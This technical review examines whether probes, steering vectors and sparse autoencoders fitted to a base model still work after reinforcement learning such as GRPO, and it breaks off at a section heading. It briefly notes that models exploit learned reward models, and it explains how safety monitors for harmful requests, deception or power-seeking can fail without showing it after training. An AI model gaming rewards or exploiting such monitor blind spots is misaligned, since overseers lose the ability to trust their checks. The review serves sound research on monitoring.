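# Whether Base-Model Interpretability Tools Keep Working as Reasoning RL Compute Grows

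## What the tools are, what reasoning RL does, and what survival means

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Much of the practical work on large language models relies on three tools. A probe detects a property from the model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output), a steering vector changes the model's behaviour when added to those activations, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into components that a person can label. Researchers fit each tool to one set of weights. Developers then train the model further, often with reasoning RL, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers or actions a program can check, usually after a written chain of thought. This training changes the weights but not the tool. Whether the tool still works afterwards depends on what "works" means and on how much training took place.

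It also depends on which model the tool came from. The base model is the model after pretraining and before any post-training. The starting model is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, from which an RL run begins. The two are the same for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The pipeline for the full DeepSeek-R1, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), alternates RL with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, so its last RL phase begins from a checkpoint that has already changed several times. Papers use "base" loosely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a starting model that had already gone through instruction tuning. If a probe from a true base model fails on a model like DeepSeek-R1,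 we can't tell from the failure alone whether RL or fine-tuning caused it.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads the vector through a linear map, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector has 1,024 entries in the small open model Qwen3-0.6B and tens of thousands in large models.

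The residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Such a rotation can break a tool fitted to the old coordinates. Suppose a probe detects a property by computing $w \cdot h$ from an activation $h$, and a rotation $R$ turns $h$ into $Rh$. The old probe now computes $w \cdot Rh$, which may have nothing to do with the property. The activation still contains the information, and a new probe with weights $Rw$ recovers the old score exactly, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h$.

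Training changes the existing weights in small increments rather than applying a clean rotation, so there is some reason to expect the old coordinates to last for a while, although nothing in the architecture keeps them fixed. Du and colleagues found only a small shift over 600 RL steps.

### Three tools

The usual probe is logistic regression. A researcher collects activations from examples with known labels and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

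$$p(\text{positive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. A simpler construction needs no fitting at all. It takes the mean activation of the positive examples, subtracts the mean of the negative ones, and scores a new activation by its projection on the result:

$$d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}, \qquad s(h) = (h - \mu) \cdot \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert},$$

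where $\mu$ is the mean over the training data.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, built both kinds of probe on Qwen3-0.6B to separate 200 mathematics questions from 200 factual ones such as trivia. The standard score is the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both probes reached 1.00 at their best layers, but a classifier that saw only word frequencies in the questions reached 0.99. A high AUC shows that something in the activations separates the two groups, but not that it is "reasoning".

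A steering vector works in the other direction. During generation, the researcher adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at some layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the dose $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector may be a difference of class means, or it may come from a sparse autoencoder. Du and colleagues took the second route. Their RL run had rewarded correct answers only inside a particular wrapper, such as an answer tag, and they added the directions that RL had strengthened to the starting model. At a dose of 10 the share of answers with a valid wrapper rose from 9% to 60%, and the share both correct and properly wrapped rose from 5% to 19%. At a dose of 20 the model fell apart and the latter figure dropped to zero. A steering vector comes with a working range of doses as well as a direction, which matters later when somebody applies it to a different checkpoint.

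A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few feature directions out of many thousands. In the TopK version that Du and colleagues use, the encoder scores every feature and keeps only the $k$ highest scores:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and training adjusts the matrices to bring the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. Their dictionary has 12,288 features for a residual stream of 1,536 dimensions and allows 32 to be active at a time. They interpreted features by looking at the tokens on which each was most active. One feature responded to arithmetic operators, and another to the start of new reasoning steps.

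### One GRPO update

Most of the RL runs relevant here use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO, an older RL algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares the model's own answers with one another. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this avoids keeping the second network's weights in memory, and practitioners often sample far more answers per question than with other methods, because an answer's score depends entirely on how it compares with the others. One update goes as follows.

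1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, with some randomness in the sampling. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage.
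4. An optimiser changes the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less so.

If one of 16 answers is right, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If eight are right, the advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Group normalisation also removes the scale of the reward. *DAPO* (2025), a widely known open recipe, rewards answers with +1 or −1, which produces the same advantages as 1 and 0.

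The checker in step 2 was a later addition to GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model. *DAPO* replaces that model with a rule-based checker, because models trained against a learned reward model tend to find outputs that score well without being good. In current descriptions of the algorithm, such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), right-or-wrong rewards from a checker are the norm.

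Step 4 has a formula as well. Write $\rho_{i,t}$ for the probability that the model being updated gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, divided by the probability that the model which wrote the answer gave to it. GRPO maximises the average over tokens and answers of

$$\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

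Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability much beyond a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ based on one batch of answers. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the output probabilities of the current model $\pi_\theta$ move away from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the starting model. For a single sampled token, the usual estimate of the penalty is $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

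Practice on the KL penalty varies. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 when it applied the R1-Zero recipe to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *DAPO* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drop the penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from where it began anyway. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for long runs because it stabilises training and preserves variety in the answers. *APO* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model scored better on a visual mathematics benchmark at most points in training, but it moved further from the reference model and did worse on general benchmarks.

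The penalty gives a frozen tool limited protection. It constrains the probabilities of output tokens, which do not change at all in the rotation example above. The reference model may also change during the run. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest model every 400 steps in the Qwen run, and the NVIDIA team also resets it, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. After a reset, the logged KL value restarts from zero, so it no longer measures the distance from the starting model.

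### Why anyone reuses an old tool

Refitting a probe after every training run takes little compute, and it is a practical remedy when the existing labels stay valid. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested safety probes with at most 1,000 labelled examples each. The labels described the prompts, such as whether a request was harmful or a text contained personal data. Prompt labels stay valid when the model changes, so refitting needs only a fresh pass to collect activations. A probe for deceptive answers is harder to refit because the new model has to generate new answers, somebody has to judge them, and a model that rarely deceives will produce few positive examples.

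The obstacle with SAEs is the compute needed to train them. Du and colleagues collected millions of activation vectors across layers and checkpoints for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Someone must also label the features again after each new dictionary is trained.

Researchers also reuse tools to compare checkpoints using the same set of features. Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 4,000 in one has no relation to feature 4,000 in another. Matching features by direction only partly helps. When Du and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse dictionary on the same activations, the best matches between the features of interest had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, against 0.05 for random directions. If dictionaries differ that much on identical data, a difference between dictionaries from two checkpoints is hard to attribute to the model's training.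 Du and colleagues therefore trained one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all the RL checkpoints, then held it fixed.

### Four senses of survival

A claim that a tool "survives" RL can mean any of four things, and papers do not always make clear which one they tested.

| Sense | What the experimenter does on the trained model | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The information survives | Fits a new probe | Refitted AUC |
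| The reading survives | Applies the old probe unchanged | Frozen AUC, on the same test examples as before |
| The steering survives | Adds the old vector at several doses | Change in behaviour at each dose |
| The dictionary survives | Encodes activations with the old SAE | Reconstruction error, and what each feature responds to |

If a frozen probe still scores well, the information must be present. But the information can also be present when the frozen probe scores badly, and in this literature it is easy to mistake evidence that the information is present for evidence that the old probe still works. For example, Nabi reports an AUC of 1.00 after GRPO, but for a probe refitted on the trained model, so the result doesn't show how the old probe would have scored.

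Duan's protocol fits a probe on the original model, freezes it, and scores that same probe on identical held-out examples before and after the model is updated. A fall in AUC of 0.05 or more counts as a large drop, and an AUC below 0.70 after the update counts as failure. The statistics exclude probes that began below 0.75. The study tests quantization (storing weights at lower precision) and LoRA fine-tuning (training small add-on matrices) but not RL, so its method is more relevant here than the rates it reports.

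AUC can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is. It depends only on how examples are ranked, so if training raises every score by the same amount, AUC doesn't change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off more often. Even without a uniform shift, performance may drop mainly at the low false-alarm rates where real monitors operate. For Duan's probe for high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, while the share of true cases it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.117. The second number is noisy because the test sets hold at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms, but the gap is large enough to justify reporting both measures.

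Steering needs its own test because reading a model's activations is a different operation from changing them. Du and colleagues found a set of features that the RL-trained model relies on but that work poorly for steering. Removing them from that model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36% to 24%. Forcing them on in the starting model raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, compared with roughly 34 from RL itself.

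Comparing a steering vector across checkpoints raises two further problems. If RL has made activations larger, the same $\alpha$ is a weaker dose, so a vector tested at only one dose can appear to have stopped working when its useful range has just moved. RL may also have already produced the behaviour the vector was meant to produce. The starting model used the wrapper 9% of the time, which left the wrapper directions much more room to increase its use than they would have in the trained model, which used it 53% of the time. A fair test therefore covers the full range of doses on both models, with random vectors of the same length as a control.

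The usual error measure for SAEs is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. In the 600-step run of Du and colleagues, the FVU rose only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.539, but the SAE was already missing about half the variance at the start. It was also trained on activations from every checkpoint, so the result does not show that an SAE trained only on the starting model would have stayed as accurate. They also report that the number of active features stayed at 32 throughout, but this is weak evidence that the SAE kept working because the TopK rule fixes that number.

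A dictionary survives only if its feature labels also stay accurate, which low error does not guarantee. A feature that used to respond to the start of a reasoning step might come to respond to any line break, with little effect on the FVU. Checking for this requires re-examining the tokens on which the feature is most active to see whether the old label still fits.

### Measures of drift

Apart from testing the tools, one can ask how far the model's internal geometry has moved. Nabi defines two measures for this. Direction stability is the cosine between a concept's direction in the starting model and its refitted direction after training:

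$$\cos(v_{\text{start}}, v_{\text{RL}}) = \frac{v_{\text{start}} \cdot v_{\text{RL}}}{\lVert v_{\text{start}} \rVert\, \lVert v_{\text{RL}} \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the direction has not moved and 0 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old. Values below 1 are to be expected even without training, because many directions can separate the same two groups. On a single checkpoint, Nabi's logistic-regression and class-mean directions had an average cosine of 0.85 with each other. The figure across GRPO was 0.45 for both kinds of direction, which is well below that. (Nabi took the GRPO model from a public repository, so the figure includes anything else that separates it from the comparison model.)

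Representation drift ignores concepts and labels. It takes the same input $x$, extracts the activation from both checkpoints, and averages one minus the cosine:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(h_{\text{start}}(x),\, h_{\text{RL}}(x)\big)\big].$$

Low drift can hide a complete failure. Suppose the second coordinate of a two-dimensional activation $(10, 1)$ carries the concept, and training turns the activation into $(10, -1)$. The cosine is 0.98 and the drift only 0.02, yet the concept has changed sign. Drift and direction stability can also diverge in practice. In Nabi's reported numbers, direction stability was lowest around layer 15 of 28 and then partly recovered, while drift kept growing and peaked at the last layer. These results only partly fit Nabi's description of the two measures as showing the same pattern across layers.

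Kernel similarity measures compare the arrangement of examples and ignore the coordinates. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the activations of $n$ inputs from one checkpoint into the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other into $Y$, subtract each column's mean, and compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

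where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when inputs that lie close together in one checkpoint do so in the other, in the same proportions. Rotating all the activations leaves it at 1. That makes CKA a sensible measure of whether structure persists and a poor one for frozen tools, since a pure rotation can destroy every old probe at a perfect CKA score.

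### Counting the amount of RL

Papers usually report the amount of RL in steps, meaning weight updates, but steps in different papers can be hard to compare. In *DeepSeekMath*, a step used a batch of 1,024 with answers of at most 1,024 tokens, on a 7-billion-parameter model. In DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen run, a step used 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens each. If the *DeepSeekMath* batch size counts answers, and if all answers in both runs had reached the maximum length, a step in the Qwen run would have involved 16 times as many tokens. Since computation is roughly proportional to model size times tokens, that step would have required about 70 times as much computation. The Qwen run's learning rate was also twice as high.

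Step counts also depend on how a step is defined. In the Qwen run, the model generated 8,192 answers at a time, which DeepSeek then split into 16 batches with one update each. A team that counted rounds of sampling instead of updates would report a sixteenth as many steps for the same training.

Steps within a single run also differ in how much they change the model. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the feature strengthening in their main run happened in the first 50 of 600 steps, and they traced an apparent later plateau to the scheduled decay of the learning rate. Question difficulty matters because, under GRPO, a batch in which the model gets every answer right, or every answer wrong, counts as a step but carries no reward signal.

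GPU-hours come closer to what a run costs, but they vary with the chip and with how efficiently the software uses it. FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, doesn't depend on the hardware, so it is the natural unit for comparing academic and industrial runs, provided the count includes sampling answers as well as updating the model. Both units measure how much compute a run uses, and a run can use a lot of it on questions from which the model learns nothing.

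The KL divergence from the start instead measures an outcome, namely how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model on a given set of prompts. Researchers can use it to compare runs with different batch sizes, learning rates and answer lengths, as long as they use the same prompts and agree on whether to count per token or per answer. Like the KL penalty, it is a poor guide to how much the model has changed internally. It can be large at a handful of tokens just because the model has learned to close every answer with a new tag, and it can be almost zero even when the model's internal coordinates have rotated.

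## Short RL runs compared with supervised fine-tuning

Much of the optimism about reusing old tools comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compares RL with supervised fine-tuning as ways to teach the same starting models new tasks. The RL-trained models kept nearly all their other abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost a good part of theirs. The paper studies catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new, and doesn't test any probes, steering vectors or SAEs. Its relevance to those tools comes mainly from an appendix, which reports that the activations of RL-trained models kept almost the same arrangement as those of the starting model.

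### The experiments

Three of the four tasks trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer mathematics questions, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. In the fourth, OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, learned to pick up a can in a simulator. RL on the language model used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, 64 answers per question and no KL penalty. Each run made one pass through the training questions. Shenfeld and colleagues give no step counts, but they note that RL on large models is too expensive to easily run to convergence, so the results describe an early stage of training.

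Supervised fine-tuning needs worked solutions to imitate. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per question from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the right answer. The chemistry solutions came from GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models therefore learned from another model's text, which proved to be the important difference from RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings, because a higher learning rate tends to increase both accuracy on the new task and forgetting, so comparing one RL run with one fine-tuning run would have shown little. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on six older benchmarks, which cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For each method, they kept the models within two points of the Pareto frontier (the models that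 no other model beats on one axis without losing on the other) and fitted a curve through them, so that the methods could be compared at the same new-task accuracy. The RL curve was almost flat, while the fine-tuning curve fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on the older benchmarks. Fine-tuning showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the RL language-model runs went no larger than 3 billion.

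Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found the same ranking in Llama and Qwen instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the case where the two methods differed most, GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on an arithmetic puzzle by 60.4 percentage points, and average accuracy on other tasks, including two safety datasets, rose by half a point. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the puzzle by 25.5 points and lowered the average on the other tasks by 36.4 points.

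For the appendix experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues gave random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to any training task, to the starting model and to RL-trained and fine-tuned models of similar new-task accuracy. They compared the activations with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that looks only at near neighbours. If $K_{ij}$ is the centred inner product of paragraphs $i$ and $j$ in one model and $L_{ij}$ the same quantity in the other, then

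$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} L_{ij}^2}},$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if the two paragraphs are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. The RL-trained model scored 0.94 against the starting model and the fine-tuned model 0.56. Like CKA, the score ignores rotations, so 0.94 is evidence that the structure of the activations persisted and leaves open whether it persisted in the old coordinates.

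### Why RL stays close to the starting model

The proposed explanation is that RL trains on-policy, meaning on answers the current model has just written. For example, a hypothetical model might answer a question correctly in digits 30% of the time, correctly in words 10%, and wrongly 60%.

1. RL samples from these probabilities, so most of what it sees is text the model already tends to write.
2. The reward filters out the wrong answers. Rescaled, the rest is 75% digits and 25% words, in the same 3:1 ratio as before.
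3. The update moves the model towards this filtered distribution, and the next round samples from the result.

Among all distributions that always answer correctly, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting distribution, here $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$. Training on a teacher who always writes the answer in words would produce an equally accurate distribution with a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. RL leaves the policy (the model's distribution over answers) close to where it started because it trains the model only on solutions the model wrote itself.

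Besides training on the model's own answers, RL differs from fine-tuning by making wrong answers less likely. To test which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two more methods on the chemistry task. One reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored the wrong ones, and it behaved much like GRPO. The other used right and wrong answers from outside the model, and it behaved like fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues ruled out the KL penalty as the main cause of RL's low forgetting. GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. They also found that fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of every epoch.

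Even on-policy data does not guarantee this protection. In a toy version of the problem, Chen and colleagues represented the model by a single bell curve that had to move from an old task to a new one. RL then lost more overlap with the old task than fine-tuning did (0.70 against 0.64). With two bell curves, both free to change, RL shifted one towards the new task and left the other largely intact on the old task, while fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the old overlap. They argue that a real language model resembles the second case, which is plausible but rests on analogy.

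### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and claim that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. Most of the evidence comes from a small image network. They pretrained it to label digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd, counting any even label as right for an even digit. Over roughly 500 runs per method, including intermediate checkpoints, forgetting on the clothing images followed a single curve when plotted against KL, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. For the language models the $R^2$ was 0.71.

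The best test of the claim was an intervention on the digit task, where one can calculate which perfectly accurate labelling lies closest to the starting network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, as expected if forgetting depends on the target distribution rather than the algorithm.

In the same experiments, the size of the change in hidden activations predicted forgetting poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.52 to 0.55, and the relation differed between training methods. If KL almost determines forgetting and activation change does not, then KL cannot determine activation change. This is less encouraging for interpretability, because a model can have a low KL and intact benchmark scores even though its activations have changed a good deal. RL may also change most of the weights. Earlier work had reported sparse RL updates, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced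 the sparsity in their runs to a low-precision number format that rounded small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

Other researchers dispute the KL claim itself. Chen and colleagues found that the relation did not always hold in their experiments. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, argue that KL on new-task prompts can stand in for forgetting only when the new and old tasks are similar, and that the relevant quantity is KL on the *old* task's prompts. They prove that the change in expected reward on the old task is at most

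$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the average KL per token on old-task answers. The bound is very loose for reasoning models. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, it guarantees a loss below 10 percentage points only if the average KL per token stays under 0.00002. It identifies the right place to measure but does not give a usable safety margin.

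### What the theory covers when training continues

Shenfeld and colleagues support the mechanism with a theorem. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient RL converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among all those that always earn the reward. The conditions are a finite set of possible answers, a right-or-wrong reward, an exponential family of policies that contains a perfect one, and update errors with a finite sum. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks do not in general form an exponential family. In the theorem, RL minimises the divergence of the new policy from the old, but in the experiments the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the old policy from the new. In the digit task the two predicted forgetting almost equally well (0.93 and 0.96).

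Even where the theorem applies, it does not cap drift, because the nearest perfect policy it identifies may be far from the starting model. In the proof, the minimum KL for a single question is exactly $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the starting model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 6.9 at $p = 0.001$, so harder questions require larger changes. Adding tasks can raise the minimum but never lower it, because the final policy must satisfy more conditions. The condition on errors also becomes a problem in long runs, since a constant error at every step, however small, has no finite total. If a developer trains in stages, each stage favours solutions near its own starting point, so the total distance can keep growing. A KL penalty has the same limitation when its reference model changes during the run.

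Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five tasks in sequence, using recent datasets that the model was less likely to have seen. With GRPO and no KL penalty, average accuracy was 59.3% when measured on each task just after training on it, and 48.5% when measured on all five at the end. With GSPO, a related RL algorithm, the figures were 70.1% and 55.9%. On 11 outside benchmarks, the starting model averaged 59.5%, and the trained models averaged 53.1% with GRPO, 50.9% with GSPO and 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning. RL still lost less than fine-tuning, but the near-absence of forgetting reported in *RL's Razor* did not hold for this sequence of unfamiliar tasks.

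A KL penalty raised GRPO's final accuracy on this model to 52.2%, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent gain across the three model sizes they tested. They also misread *RL's Razor* as attributing the protection partly to such a penalty, when Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

### Three ways of adapting the same models

Old benchmarks cover only part of what a safety monitor should track. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured 15 behaviours more relevant to safety monitoring, including refusal of harmful requests, hallucination, sycophancy, acceptance of correction and power-seeking. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO. For two of the models, they also tried fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

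The RL runs were short, at 150 steps for mathematics and 200 for programming, with 16 answers of at most 1,024 tokens per question. Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, scores moved by an average of 1.53 percentage points under RL and 4.96 under fine-tuning. A statistical test with a margin of 5 points classed 3 of the 60 scores as shifted after RL and 18 after fine-tuning. All three RL shifts occurred in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were improvements, and the third was a large increase in hallucination. The RL average is therefore reassuring about most behaviours, but anyone monitoring Llama-3.1-8B for hallucination would have faced this increase within 200 steps.

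Raising the KL penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 reduced the damage from fine-tuning, cutting the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points. These figures come from two models and a finer breakdown of the benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.53 for RL. The result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that RL hardly needs the penalty, because a penalty matters more when the training text comes from outside the model and pulls it away from the outputs it would normally produce.

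Elcock and colleagues' comparison is less tightly controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*. They used one random seed and matched the runs on the amount of training data rather than the accuracy reached. They also gave fine-tuning a learning rate two to four times as high as RL's, so larger updates may explain some of the gap. Their RL runs included a small KL penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the penalty's effect from that of on-policy sampling.

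For the internal measurements, Elcock and colleagues built a class-mean direction for each of seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. They then divided the distance between the two class means after training by the distance before:

$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \rVert_{\text{trained}}}{\lVert \mu_{+} - \mu_{-} \rVert_{\text{start}}}.$$

RL left the ratio close to 1, while fine-tuning compressed several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking. With the weakest KL penalty, the refusal ratio in one Qwen model was 0.87, and stronger penalties raised it to 0.92. Compression on this scale could matter for a frozen tool because, even if the direction stays fixed, the scores of harmful and harmless requests move closer together. An alarm threshold set on the starting model may then no longer separate them.

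However, the separation ratio captures only changes in the length of the difference between the means, not changes in its direction. If the difference changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, the ratio is 1, but a probe along the first axis no longer separates the groups. Nabi did measure changes in direction, though in another model and for other concepts, and reports an average cosine of 0.45 between directions before and after GRPO.

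Elcock and colleagues found that changes in concept distance correlated with changes in behaviour across checkpoints, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. *RL's Razor* found only a weak link between activation change and forgetting, but it measured the total movement of activations in a small image network, while Elcock and colleagues measured one concept at a time and the behaviour that belongs to it. Measuring individual concepts this way looks more promising for monitoring. However, two of the seven correlations were negative, so a developer would need to learn from earlier checkpoints whether a growing distance means more or less of the behaviour. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

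During fine-tuning, some behavioural scores, such as the one for sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from those of the starting model. A behavioural score near its original value therefore does not show that the activations have also returned.

### What a global similarity score leaves out

These results alone don't show that old tools still work, because models with similar outputs may have different activations, and the tools may fail even when activations are similar.

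Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have very different representations. In the models they consider, each possible output has a vector, and the most likely output is the one whose vector best matches the final activation. They construct the second model by shuffling these vectors among the outputs and moving the activations to match, so that the most likely output stays the same. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become nearly certain of the same predictions and the KL divergence approaches zero, but no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence does imply similar representations under an added boundedness condition.

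A short RL run starts from the starting model's own weights, so it is unlikely to produce anything as extreme as the shuffled example. But the positive result doesn't show that frozen tools will keep working. Its measure of similarity is whether an invertible linear map nearly connects the two representations, and a frozen probe does not apply that map.

The second step fails because similarity scores give most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports that disturbing one principal component (one of the perpendicular directions that together account for the variance) changes CKA in proportion to the square of that component's variance, so a direction with a tenth of the variance has a hundredth of the effect. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that language representations reduced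 to their top 300 components still had a CKA of 0.993 with the originals.

Probe accuracy can fall well before the CKA similarity score changes detectably. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest. CKA changed detectably only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

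These invented numbers show how large the discrepancy can be. Activations have 12 uncorrelated coordinates. The first ten carry properties such as topic and style, and each has a variance of 10. Coordinate 11 is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and coordinate 12 is +1 or −1 depending on an unrelated property, so both have a variance of 1. A probe reads coordinate 11 and starts with a perfect AUC.

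| Change during training (invented) | CKA | Frozen AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 11 becomes random | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coordinates 11 and 12 swap places | 1.000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One of the first ten coordinates becomes random | 0.900 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The CKA values follow from summing squared variances. The total is $10 \times 10^2 + 1 + 1 = 1002$. Removing coordinate 11 reduces it to 1001, and removing one high-variance coordinate reduces it to 902. The probe still works only in the case with the lowest similarity score.

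The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a result similar to that last row. Moving a single data point in one of two identical representations reduced their CKA almost to zero but left the classes as separable as before. The 0.56 for fine-tuned models therefore does not prove that a probe would have failed on them. These results are for CKA and may not carry over to CKNNA. But CKNNA sums the same kind of inner products over fewer pairs, so it probably shares the bias towards high-variance directions.

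Another limitation is that the 0.94 was computed on random Wikipedia paragraphs, which contain few harmful requests and hardly any deceptive answers or chains of thought. A direction that separates such cases may barely vary between these paragraphs. If so, it contributed almost nothing to the score, whether or not training changed it. Computing the score on a probe's own test prompts would fix this, but the score would still be biased towards high-variance directions. Only running the frozen probe on labelled examples shows whether it still works.

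## Frozen probes that fail while retrained probes succeed

A frozen probe can fail even though the information it needs is still in the activations. If a retrained probe recovers the old score, a developer can repair the frozen probe, but if the retrained probe also scores badly, adjusting the frozen one won't help.

### A large rotation with an uncertain cause

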